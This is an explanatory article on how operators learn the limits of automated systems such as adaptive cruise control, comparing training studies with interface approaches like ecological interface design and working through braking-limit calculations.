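# Communicating automation limits to human operators: training versus interface design

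## What automation limits are and how operators learn of them

An automation limit is a condition in which an automated system cannot do its task safely because of its design, its sensors or a fault. Autopilots, ship navigation systems, plant controllers and driving aids in cars all have such limits. The operator has to notice when the system reaches a limit and take over. Operators can learn about these limits beforehand through training, or during use from the interface. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, disagree about how much each method can achieve and whether safety should depend on operators knowing the limits at all.

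### Supervisory control

Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), for example, holds a speed that the driver sets. When the car comes up behind slower traffic, sensors estimate the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the system works the accelerator and brakes to keep a set time gap, according to the US road safety agency NHTSA. The driver watches the system and occasionally performs a takeover, which means resuming control from the automation.

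Moving from controlling to monitoring affects what the operator knows. A driver who works the pedals follows every change in the gap to the car ahead, because each one requires a foot movement. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, point out that monitoring breaks this link between perceiving and acting, which can harm the operator's mental model, the working idea of how a system behaves and when it will fail.

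SAE International, an association of engineers, classifies the division of labour in cars into six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). ACC alone is Level 1. Level 2, or partial driving automation, controls both steering and speed, but under the *SAE J3016 visual chart* (2021) the driver must still supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. Only systems at Level 3 and above perform the whole driving task while they are on. The levels describe the role the design assigns to the driver, not what the driver actually does. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a person who stops watching the road with ACC on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment.

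### Four kinds of limit

Some limits come from the conditions for which engineers designed the system. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for adaptive cruise control (ACC) describes a system for highways, which exclude pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles (ISO, 2018). A driver may be able to switch ACC on in a city street even though engineers did not design it for use there.

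Other limits concern how strongly the system can act, so it may detect a hazard but lack the power to deal with it. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visibile*, simulated an ACC that could use at most a third of the car's braking power, a deceleration of 0.28 g (g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s²). They modelled it on the system in a 2004 Mercedes-Benz E-Class.

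A sensor limit is a failure to detect. Heavy rain weakens a radar signal, which in Seppelt and Lee's simulator made the ACC lose the car ahead for up to about five seconds at a time and accelerate towards its set speed of 55 mph. Stationary objects are a more ordinary example. The ISO standard does not require ACC to react to stationary or slow-moving objects. Owners may not know about this limit. When NHTSA studied early adopters of ACC, only two participants understood that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles.

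Faults are the remaining kind of limit. Lee and Seppelt recount the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship's navigation system lost its GPS signal and fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The electronic chart still showed the ship on its intended course. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours while the error grew, and they overlooked lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water.

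These limits differ in how easily an operator can notice them. Seppelt and Lee contrast braking limits with sensor limits. If the car ahead brakes too hard for the ACC, the driver can see the cause. If rain keeps the radar from detecting the car ahead, that car may be doing nothing unusual, and the rain is only a rough guide because the driver cannot tell how much of it will make the radar fail.

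### A worked example

The effect of the braking limit can be calculated. Suppose two cars are travelling at 55 mph, and the rear car uses adaptive cruise control (ACC) with a 1.5 s gap and a maximum braking rate of 0.28 g. The lead car brakes at 0.75 g to a stop. (In the most severe of Seppelt and Lee's simulated events, the lead car braked at this rate for only one second.) A car braking steadily from speed *v* at deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*).

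| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of both cars | 55 mph | 24.6 m/s |
| Gap between them | 24.6 × 1.5 | about 37 m |
| Stopping distance of the lead car at 0.75 g | 24.6² ÷ (2 × 7.36) | about 41 m |
| Road available to the ACC car | 37 + 41 | about 78 m |
| Road the ACC car needs at 0.28 g | 24.6² ÷ (2 × 2.75) | about 110 m |
| Speed on reaching the stopped car | √(24.6² − 2 × 2.75 × 78) | about 13 m/s |

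Unless the driver brakes, the ACC car hits the stationary lead car at about 13 m/s (30 mph), even though nothing has broken and the radar has tracked the lead car throughout. The driver can prevent the crash by braking as hard as the lead car did, but must start within about 2.8 s of when the lead car begins to slow. Those 2.8 s include the time to notice the problem and move a foot to the pedal.

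The calculation assumes that both cars start at the same speed, that each reaches its full deceleration immediately and that no emergency braking system activates. A real ACC takes time to respond, which would make the impact harder, while automatic emergency braking might soften or prevent it. The braking limit also varies between systems. Lee and Seppelt diagram an ACC that changes state when the required deceleration exceeds 0.2 g.

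### Four ways to tell the driver

A manual can give the system's braking limit as a number or as a phrase, such as the ISO standard's "limited deceleration capabilities". Both are accurate but give drivers little help on the road. Seppelt and Lee told all their participants about the 0.28 g maximum before the drive, but a driver who has heard the figure still has to convert it into a braking distance, and few people think of braking in units of g.

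An instructor can do that conversion for the driver. The instructor might explain that ACC can handle gentle slowing but cannot match an emergency stop, and have the learner practise braking when the brake lights ahead come on suddenly. This is limitation-focused training, which teaches specific situations in which a system may fail. Responsibility-focused training would leave out most of these details and teach drivers that they are still driving, so they must keep watching and be ready to brake at any time.

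A warning is a signal that the system gives only when it reaches a limit or is about to. In the example, a chime could sound when the ACC reaches 0.28 g and the gap is still closing, though any delay in the chime would reduce the driver's 2.8 s. Drivers do not need to understand a limit to respond to such a signal. In the NHTSA study that found drivers knew so little about the stopped-vehicle limit, all but one responded to the alerts when critical events exceeded the system's limits. But the system can warn only of problems it detects, so the chime would not sound for a car that the radar has missed.

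A continuous display always shows how close the automation is to its limits. Seppelt and Lee built one for adaptive cruise control (ACC), and drivers with the display braked sooner in traffic than drivers without it. The display is a yellow shape on a small screen. The shape sinks as the time gap to the car ahead shrinks, widens as the two cars' speeds diverge, and grows taller as the time to collision falls. Dashed lines mark the point at which the ACC can brake no harder.

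The worked example shows why a single measure would not be enough. Two seconds after the lead car begins to brake, the time gap is still about 1.45 s, close to its setting, because the ACC car has slowed as well. But the time to collision, at the cars' current speeds, has dropped to 3 s. The shape would therefore have moved very little down the screen but grown in size. The display also shows the sensor limit. The yellow fades to grey as rain gets heavier, and the shape freezes while the radar has lost the car ahead.

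### Knowledge in the head and in the world

Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) distinguishes knowledge in the head, which a person has learned and can recall, from knowledge in the world, which a person can perceive in the surroundings at the time. Norman borrowed an old Saab whose key would come out of the ignition only when the car was in reverse. Nothing in the car indicated this, so a driver had to know it already to get the key out. A manual or a lesson puts knowledge of an automation limit in the head, while a warning or a display puts it in the world.

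Norman describes a tradeoff between knowledge in the head and knowledge in the world. Knowledge in the head is quick to use once learned well, but learning it can take considerable effort, and people have to retrieve it at the right moment. Knowledge in the world needs no learning and serves as its own reminder, but people have to find and interpret it, too much of it creates clutter, and it disappears if the surroundings change. Norman thinks people do best with both. He also divides a reminder into a signal that something needs remembering, which a page in a manual lacks, and a message about what to remember, which a bare chime lacks.

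Whether operators can safely rely on remembering a limit depends on how memory works. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) describes working memory as the small store in which people hold and manipulate information. It holds about four items, or chunks, for 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Long-term memory has no known practical capacity limit, and some of its contents last a lifetime. To act on something learned in training, a driver has to retrieve it from long-term memory into working memory, which is already occupied with traffic. In the braking example, the driver has less than three seconds to do this, and stress may make recall harder.

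Misunderstanding automation's limits leads to two opposite errors, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation where it fails, and disuse is refusing it where it works. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates misuse with the crew of the *Royal Majesty* and disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* applies the terms to systems that only give advice, where misuse means accepting incorrect advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice. A method of communicating limits has to guard against both errors, because an attempt to reduce misuse can easily make people afraid to use the system at all.

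### Skills, rules and reasoning

Operators can also use the same knowledge in different ways. Jens Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, instruction or a written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person then has to form an explicit goal, reason from a mental model of how the system works and test possible plans, in thought or by trial.

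Rasmussen uses a flowmeter on a control panel to illustrate three ways an operator can respond to the same instrument. An operator who keeps the needle at its set point by correcting each small deviation is using skill. One who sees flow with the valve shut and recalibrates the meter is following a rule. If the meter still shows flow after recalibration, the rule no longer helps, and the operator has to think about the pipes and valves, where there could be a leak.

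Most lessons and warnings about limits give operators rules, such as "if the car ahead brakes hard, brake". Rules suit situations that designers or trainers anticipated and prepared for. In situations nobody anticipated, the operator may have only knowledge-based reasoning left. Rasmussen cites the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who testified to Congress after its accident. One of them, Frederick, said that if you go "beyond what the designers think might happen, then the indications are insufficient". Another, Faust, described searching several procedures for the right one when no procedure existed for what was happening.

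Ecological interface design (EID) grew out of this analysis. It is a method of displaying the physical constraints that govern a system, so that operators can reason about any state, including those no one prepared them for. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *Ecological Interface Design*, wanted displays that support all three kinds of behaviour without forcing people to think harder than the task demands. Seppelt and Lee's yellow shape applies the method to ACC.

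### Three positions

Those who prioritize training argue that operators should learn a system's limits before using it, so that they know where to expect failures and how to respond. Others prioritize interface design and want the system to show its limits while it runs, so that operators need not recall them under pressure. A third view is that safety should depend less on operators knowing the limits, and that designers should reduce the limits, restrict where a system can operate, or add protection that works even when the operator has noticed nothing.

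## The case for teaching operators the limits

With training, an operator can learn a limit days before encountering it, with nothing else to attend to. A driver who gets the same information from the interface has to absorb it while the car is moving, and in the braking example had to start braking within 2.8 seconds.

Training can also help when the automation has not detected its own problem and the interface shows nothing or something false, provided operators remember what they learned. No chime will sound for a stopped car that the radar has missed. On the *Royal Majesty*, an officer who knew that the navigation system could keep running without GPS would have had a reason to doubt the electronic chart and check it against the shore lights.

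Operators must know how to interpret even a display that works. In Seppelt and Lee's ACC display, the yellow shape fades to grey in heavy rain. A driver who does not know that rain weakens a radar signal may take the grey for a fault in the screen. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses a similar problem in plants that make products in batches, where conditions have to follow a set course over time. The person monitoring must know that course to spot a departure from it, which requires "either special training or special displays".

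### What operators lose when they only monitor

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that automation removes the practice an operator needs to take over from it.

An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the judgement of how much to correct and when, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may have become a novice again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator has to take over, and an operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether strange readings come from the fault or from clumsy control.

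Long-term knowledge suffers as well. People retrieve most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that her readers passed an exam in and have not thought about since. Operators also have to develop their knowledge of a process by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. She expected people taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises to understand and remember little of it, so her argument gives little support to training that consists only of a manual. She also reported a concern that operators monitoring automated systems in her day were relying on skills from their years of manual operation, which later generations would not have.

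Her third subject is what she calls working storage, the operator's current picture of the process, made up of predictions, decisions and planned actions. It resembles working memory but holds more information for longer. Building it takes time, and operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. No course can supply this picture, because it depends on the plant's state that day. An operator who has to act quickly after a period of monitoring will act on very little information.

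Training can only partly make up for this. Bainbridge suggested that operators could "buy time" with manual responses they had practised so often that they needed little thought. Operators would have to practise frequently on a realistic simulator, and trainers would have to be sure that the responses covered every category of failure. She did not think this would work for failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. Those need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

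The kind of practice operators need depends on what they are learning. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. They can learn to recognise some faults from simple pictures of the control panel, but faults that appear as changes over time require a simulator that shows those changes. For faults that nobody has foreseen, trainers can teach only general strategies. Bainbridge saw an irony in drilling operators to follow written procedures when their job is to think for themselves in situations the procedures don't cover. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

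She also speculated that operators may learn less about the plant from a display so clear that they can take it in without thinking. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have had to think about its meaning. Her speculation gives advocates of training a reason to worry about operators who have known the plant only through a good display and may lose that display in an emergency.

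### From pilots to drivers

Airline pilots study cockpit automation and practise with it in simulators before they carry passengers. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, used aviation's experience to work towards minimum training standards for drivers of partially automated cars. They would teach drivers how the systems work and where they fail, as well as drivers' own weaknesses, such as difficulty monitoring something that seldom goes wrong. Drivers need the second part because they may know every limit of a system and still not be looking when the car reaches one.

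The comparison with pilots is limited because pilots return to the simulator throughout their careers, while most drivers never have another lesson after passing their test. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* that drivers also have no widely agreed standard of training for automation. Some authorities have begun to act. In 2025 China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines that require carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems.

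### Lists, explanations and practice

The simplest form of training is a list of limits. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compiled one from published research and carmakers' manuals. It includes four limits of ACC: the system may miss a motorcycle, detect a car cutting in only once it has fully entered the lane, brake too weakly for an emergency stop, or fail to detect a stationary vehicle. It also includes four limits of lane keeping assistance (LKA), which steers a car back when it starts to drift out of its lane. LKA may fail in fog, at lane closures marked with cones, on sharp curves and where the lane markings have faded.

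A driver who sees fog is meant to recognize it from the list and take over. The items on the list are rules in Rasmussen's sense, and they depend on clear writing. The same researchers reviewed manuals from 12 carmakers and found ACC under several names, including Dynamic Radar Cruise Control and Distronic Plus, with activation speeds from 25 to 45 mph.

Explaining how the system works is meant to let drivers work out its limits for themselves. Someone who knows that LKA uses a camera to detect painted lane lines can expect trouble in fog, on worn paint, or behind a lorry that hides the line, without having memorised these cases. Advocates of training have this mental model in mind when they say that learning helps people interpret any display. But drivers have to make the inference in traffic, and they may get it wrong.

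Operators can practice responding in a simulator or on a test track as the automation reaches a limit. This practice is meant to speed up their response, since a person who has braked several times when adaptive cruise control failed should brake faster the next time. It is also meant to change what they expect, because a driver who has read that a system can fail but has only seen it work has little reason to keep checking it.

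Courses often mix these methods, which makes it hard to tell which part had an effect. Some also include elements of responsibility-focused training.

### Gains in knowledge

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments run for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. In the first, 60 people watched a video about ACC, LKA and Highway Driving Assist, Hyundai's Level 2 system. The video explained what each system does, how to switch it on and off, what its indicators mean and where it may fail. Twenty people received only this basic training. Another 20 also learned about overtrust, distraction and other driver-related problems. The remaining 20 received feedback on a test they took before the video, seeing the correct answers and going over their mistakes with the experimenter.

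Everyone took the test before and after training. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Training | ACC | LKA | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic video | 70 → 82 | 81 → 87 | 60 → 75 |
| Basic video and driver issues | 75 → 86 | 80 → 90 | 65 → 76 |
| Basic video and feedback | 62 → 91 | 80 → 92 | 64 → 80 |

All the gains were statistically significant except the one for LKA after the basic video. The feedback group gained the most on ACC, 29 points against 11 or 12 in the other groups, but two features of the design inflate that figure. The test after training used the same questions as the test before it, and only the feedback group had seen the answers. That group also started with the lowest ACC score, so it had the most room to improve.

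The second experiment kept the content the same and varied the delivery. Another 60 people, in groups of 15, learned about the systems either from a video or in a 2023 Hyundai Elantra on a test track. In each setting, half watched a demonstration and half practised, either by answering questions during the video or by driving three laps with the systems on. Training in the car raised scores more than the video did, after the researchers adjusted for starting knowledge and other characteristics. The advantage was clearest for the Level 2 system, where scores rose from 79% to 96% among people who watched a demonstration in the car and from 74% to 81% among those who watched one on video. Adding questions to the video closed most of that gap, with scores rising from 80% to 93%.

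Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested three teaching formats on 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used such systems. Some read extracts from owner's manuals, some studied a short illustrated lesson, and some practised the eight listed limits in a simulator. The lesson improved understanding of the limits the most, and drivers who studied it scored significantly higher than those who read the manual extracts.

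This seems to contradict Bainbridge, who expected little from instruction without practice. But a quiz measures whether people can state what they know, while she was concerned with whether they could use it to run a process, perhaps long afterwards.

### Gains in behaviour

After the test, participants in the first AAA Foundation experiment drove in a simulator, where Zhang, Kim and Brennan asked them to switch each system off when they thought it had reached its limits. The three groups made the right decision between 68% and 72% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Drivers who switched a system off after it had reached its limits took an average of 9.8 seconds to do so with basic training, 10.5 seconds with the added material on driver issues and 11.1 seconds with feedback. The group with the largest gain in knowledge was no quicker than the others.

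The situation affected drivers' responses far more than the training did. Nearly all drivers (98%) responded correctly to heavy traffic, but only 48% did so when the lane markings faded and 43% in a dark tunnel. A likely reason is that a true-or-false test names the condition, while on the road drivers have to notice it themselves, without what Norman calls a signal.

On one measure, lane position, drivers who had learned about overtrust and distraction were steadier than those who had received feedback. The researchers suggest that the extra material made them more cautious, but steadier steering does not show that they knew when to take over.

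The second experiment gave much the same result. Across nine situations, drivers in each of the four groups made the correct decision between 67% and 71% of the time. When a vehicle ahead hid the lane line, only 10 of the 60 drivers responded correctly, although anyone who understood how LKA finds the lane could have worked out the danger. There were 28 collisions in the 540 simulator runs. Twelve happened on a sharp curve with ACC on, mostly because drivers did not anticipate the curve or did not realise that ACC would not slow down for it, even though they had completed their training only a short time before.

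Practice in the car gave no clear advantage either. With ACC, drivers who had practised on the track took about 10 seconds to respond, compared with 5.6 seconds for those who had watched a demonstration there. The researchers suggest that handling unfamiliar systems in a real car may have overloaded the learners. They also suggest that in-car training helped in situations like those on the track, which included only two kinds of limit, but their counts give this little support. At a construction zone, 18 of the 30 drivers trained in the car responded correctly, compared with 17 of the 30 trained by video.

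Neither experiment had an untrained group, so the results can show only that no version of the training led to better decisions than another, not that training leaves behaviour unchanged. In the first experiment, the simulated systems also kept working properly in every situation, and a few drivers said afterwards that they had left a system on because they saw nothing wrong. That complicates the measurement, but real systems also often work for a while in conditions they are not designed for, and drivers who see this may stop believing what they were taught.

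### Where training changed what drivers did

Wang and colleagues found a clearer gain in a simulator experiment with 48 novice drivers. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, which lets drivers do other things until the system signals them to take over. A baseline group of 16 received only basic instruction in using the system. A second group of 16 also discussed real crashes and learned about the system's limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibilities. The third group did all this and then practised takeovers. They learned to look around, disengage the automation and then choose a manoeuvre. They repeated the sequence four times, with feedback on speed and accuracy after each attempt.

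During the test, the drivers were doing arithmetic or a memory task when the car warned them of a construction zone or thick fog 6 or 10 seconds ahead. Both groups with the fuller training took control about 0.8 seconds sooner than the baseline group. At the road's 120 km/h limit, a car travels about 27 m in that time.

Drivers who had practised took over no faster than those given only knowledge and attitude training, but they rated their workload lower than either of the other groups did. During takeovers, they kept closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group. They also completed less of the arithmetic task before the takeover request and looked more often at the mirrors and the roadside.

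This is good evidence that training can improve how drivers respond to a takeover request. It is much weaker evidence that training helps them recognise a limit unaided, as drivers must often do at Level 2, because the car in this study always gave notice. The training also covered both knowledge and attitude, so the faster takeovers may be due as much to the material on responsibility as to any facts about the system. The researchers tested everyone immediately after training, so the study does not show how long the benefit lasts.

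Training can also change behaviour for the worse. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute gave 96 drivers a modified Infiniti Q50 whose steering assistance could be set to high or low capability. The training described either a high-capability or a low-capability system, which matched the car for some drivers and overstated or understated its capability for others. The participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they sent text messages, watched videos or just drove. Midway through, either the steering assistance unexpectedly failed and the car began to leave its lane, or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

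On public roads, drivers whose training had set high expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whatever the car could do. They were also more likely to have their hands off just before the surprise event. Yet neither the training nor the system's capability affected how quickly drivers responded to the event. Several drivers, including some from every training condition, did not brake for the slow vehicle and relied on adaptive cruise control (ACC) instead.

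The surprise had a larger effect than the lesson. Afterwards, drivers in every condition kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, and paid less attention to the texts and videos. Every driver experienced a surprise, so there was no comparison group, and some of the change may have come simply from time on the track. Still, the result fits the idea that people supervise automation more carefully once they have seen it fail.

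Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested that idea directly in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers exposed some of them to rare failures of the aid during training. These people later looked up more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, but the exposure did not reliably stop people from following a wrong recommendation. Of the three methods, practice with failures has the most direct evidence of making operators check.

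### Explanation and unwarranted trust

A serious objection to explaining limits is that training meant to prevent misuse could encourage it. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. People who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why it might err, trust and reliance rose, even when the detector did not deserve it. An explanation can apparently make errors seem understandable and therefore forgivable.

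The finding is partly good news for training. When an aid performs better than the person using it, an explanation that restores trust prevents disuse. But explaining why errors occur is dangerous without also teaching how often they occur, how to recognise the conditions that lead to them and what to do about them. What the training emphasises also matters. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite work by Singer and colleagues (2024) in which training that stressed what a system could do led to overconfidence, even though the information was accurate. The hands-off driving in the Virginia Tech study is consistent with this result.

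Practice may counteract some of this trust. In the second AAA Foundation experiment, drivers who practised in the real car gave the systems an average trust score of 52, compared with 62 for those who watched a demonstration in the car and 66 for those who practised by video. But the more sceptical drivers were no better at deciding when to switch a system off. Wang and colleagues found faster takeovers but no significant difference in trust between their groups. Trust scores are therefore a poor measure of whether training has worked, and the objection applies mainly to courses that change people's attitudes to a system but not how they supervise it.

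Greater use of automation is just as hard to interpret. In Zhang, Guo and colleagues' road test, participants who had studied the illustrated lesson switched on ACC 1.45 times as often as those who had read the manuals, and LKA 1.4 times as often. The researchers consider this safer engagement because the same participants showed more awareness of when they would need to take control. But it may equally reflect the extra trust that Dzindolet and colleagues warned about, since how often drivers switched a system on doesn't indicate whether they switched it off in time.

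## The case for showing limits on the interface

Drivers in the AAA Foundation experiments often missed limits they had just learned about. Advocates of interface design would have drivers recognize a sign on the dashboard rather than recall a lesson about worn lane paint when they see it on the road.

Unlike training, a display can also track the present situation. Suppose a car with ACC is closing at 12 m/s on a car that holds a steady speed. From 37 m away, it has to decelerate at 0.20 g to avoid a collision, which an ACC with a 0.28 g limit can manage. From 20 m away, it has to decelerate at 0.37 g, so the driver must intervene. Even a driver who has learned the limit perfectly has to judge distance and closing speed to tell these cases apart.

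Limits also differ between cars that look alike from the driver's seat. Perrier, Louw and Carsten point out in *Usability testing of three visual HMIs for assisted driving* (HMIs are human-machine interfaces) that some adaptive cruise control systems can brake to a full stop, while others need the driver to take over below about 20 mph. Nothing on the dashboard shows which kind a car has, so drivers must look it up or find out by trial and error.

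### Automation that works as designed

Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues for the interface from experience in aviation. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule* that Skraaning and Jamieson's 2023 classification of automation failures was meant to help people design training scenarios. Mumaw sees some value in classifying failures but thinks the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour. This view also covers accidents in which the automation did what its designers intended but the crew misunderstood it.

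Mumaw says the interface should show pilots the state of the autoflight system, which flies the aircraft for them, along with its current targets and anything that limits its ability to reach them. It should also show whether the system is approaching an operational boundary, whether its data are valid, whether its behaviour makes sense in the wider operation, and how pilots can intervene. On the *Royal Majesty*, a prominent sign that the position data were no longer valid would have contradicted the false track on the chart. Mumaw has also worked on a supplementary cockpit display that uses simple graphics to show what the autoflight system is doing and what it will do next.

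Pilots are a good test of the argument because they train far more than drivers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily. If training cannot fully compensate for a confusing interface in a cockpit, a short video is unlikely to do so in a car. But accidents are a biased sample, since they leave out the flights on which a well-trained crew was not misled by a poor display. CSET also recommends qualification standards for what users understand, so it does not treat a better interface as a replacement for training.

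### Where warnings and training rank in safety engineering

Safety engineers have a general ranking of protective measures that puts training at the bottom. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, lists five kinds of measure from most to least effective. Engineers should move down the list only when the measures above are infeasible or do not reduce the risk enough. The table applies the list to the braking limit of ACC.

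| Rank | Measure | Example for the braking limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design | Let ACC use the car's full braking power |
| 2 | Alter the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe | Raise the minimum gap from 1.5 s to 3 s |
| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | Fit automatic emergency braking |
| 4 | Provide warning devices | Sound a chime when ACC reaches 0.28 g |
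| 5 | Use signage, procedures, training and protective equipment | Explain the limit in a manual or a lesson |

The Department of Defense adds that engineers should avoid relying on the fifth group alone where a mishap could be critical or catastrophic. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide for defence procurement staff, suggests why training ranks below warnings. Both are susceptible to human error, but training is also susceptible to staff turnover. Similarly, a driver who borrows or rents a car hears its warning chime but has not been trained to use it.

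The ranking only partly supports using the interface. It ranks kinds of measure, so a well-designed course could still do more good than a badly designed alarm. It also has no obvious place for a continuous display, which does more than alert people to a hazard, and it puts labels and "other visual graphics" in the bottom group with training. The top three ranks support the view that safety should depend on neither training nor the interface. Slides on the standard from NDIA, a US defence industry association, likewise note that no amount of training or warning can move a hazard into the "eliminated" category.

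A display that operators must act on immediately also becomes a hazard if it fails. The Department of Defense puts such software in the second-highest of its five categories of control over a system. If a mishap could be catastrophic, developers have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Showing limits on the screen instead of relying on operators to remember them therefore shifts some of the burden of reliability to the software.

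### How ecological interface design works

Most warnings reduce many different conditions to one signal. In *Application of ecological interface design to driver support systems*, Lee, Hoffman and colleagues contrast such warnings with ecological interface design (EID), which shows how a threat is developing and lets the operator decide what counts as a threat. They note that designers have used EID successfully in settings as different as neonatal intensive care and nuclear power plants.

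The designer starts by analysing the work to find the constraints that determine whether an action can succeed. When one car follows another, these constraints come from distance and speed, because a car needs a certain amount of road to slow down. The designer then chooses variables that express the constraints. Seppelt and Lee took theirs from an analysis of how drivers keep their distance, assess a situation and avoid collisions.

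The designer next looks for a picture that shows how the variables are related, so that the operator doesn't have to calculate it. Three numbers would contain the same information as a well-chosen shape, but the driver would have to combine them. The designer then adds the automation's limits to the picture and tests whether people read it as intended.

Three variables control the yellow shape in Seppelt and Lee's display:

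- Time headway, the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed, sets how high the shape sits. Above 7 s, the shape moves off the display.
- Inverse time to collision, the closing speed divided by the distance, sets the shape's vertical size, which reaches the full height of the display at the point of collision.
- Relative speed, the driver's speed minus the speed of the car ahead, sets the shape's width.

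The inverse of time to collision is more useful here than time to collision itself. Two cars at the same speed will never collide, so their time to collision is infinite, which no screen can draw, while the inverse is zero. The inverse also grows with the danger, so the shape on the screen gets bigger.

When the driver is closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape is a triangle like a yield sign. The shape becomes a trapezoid, which the researchers intended to look unthreatening, when the car ahead pulls away. Dashed lines mark the braking limit, and another line near the bottom marks a time headway of about 1.5 s.

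Width and height work well together because, if the screen scales both evenly, the triangle's area is proportional to how hard the car has to brake. If the car ahead holds its speed, the deceleration needed to avoid hitting it is *r*²/(2*d*), where *r* is the relative speed and *d* the distance. This equals half of *r* multiplied by *r*/*d*, the inverse time to collision. The triangle's width and height represent these two quantities, and its area is half their product. The driver sees the triangle grow much as a real obstacle looms through the windscreen.

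The next table follows the variables through the earlier worked example of hard braking.

| Time since the lead car began to brake | Time headway | Relative speed | Time to collision | Inverse time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.50 s | 0 m/s | infinite | 0 per second |
| 1 s | 1.58 s | 4.6 m/s | 7.5 s | 0.13 per second |
| 2 s | 1.45 s | 9.2 m/s | 3.0 s | 0.33 per second |

Time headway increases during the first second, because the ACC car is slowing down faster than the gap is closing. A driver with only that measure would think the situation was improving. But none of the three variables includes how hard the lead car is braking. A driver who waited for the shape to cross the dashed lines could therefore lose much of the 2.8 s available. The display is most useful if the driver reacts to the shape's growth before it reaches those lines.

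### Results in traffic and in rain

Seppelt and Lee tested the display with 24 drivers in a simulator, randomly assigning each to drive with or without it. Everyone made four 20-minute drives, two of them with ACC available. In one, set in heavy traffic, the lead car repeatedly braked too hard for the ACC. In the other, rain made the radar lose the lead car. Each drive contained up to 44 failures, ranging from barely perceptible to clearly threatening, but a failure could occur only while ACC was on.

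In traffic, drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures became more severe. Drivers with the display braked sooner, and about equally soon at every level of severity. There were five collisions without the display and none with it. Seppelt and Lee report this difference as statistically significant, but five is a small number of events. If the display had no effect and each collision was equally likely in either group, all five would fall in the same group about one time in sixteen. The braking times are stronger evidence because they come from many more events.

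Both groups knew the 0.28 g figure, so the traffic result shows what a display adds to a verbal instruction. It does not show that a display is better than training, because a group that had practised responding to hard braking might have done just as well without one. The display needed little explanation. Drivers learned that the shape conveyed speed and distance, but the researchers did not tell them which variables controlled it or what the dashed lines meant.

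The display didn't put drivers off using ACC either. Between failures, they had ACC switched on about two-thirds of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. In traffic, drivers with the display were more likely to step in before the lead car's hardest braking. But over both kinds of drive, drivers made 38 safe interventions with the display and 27 without it, which was not a significant difference.

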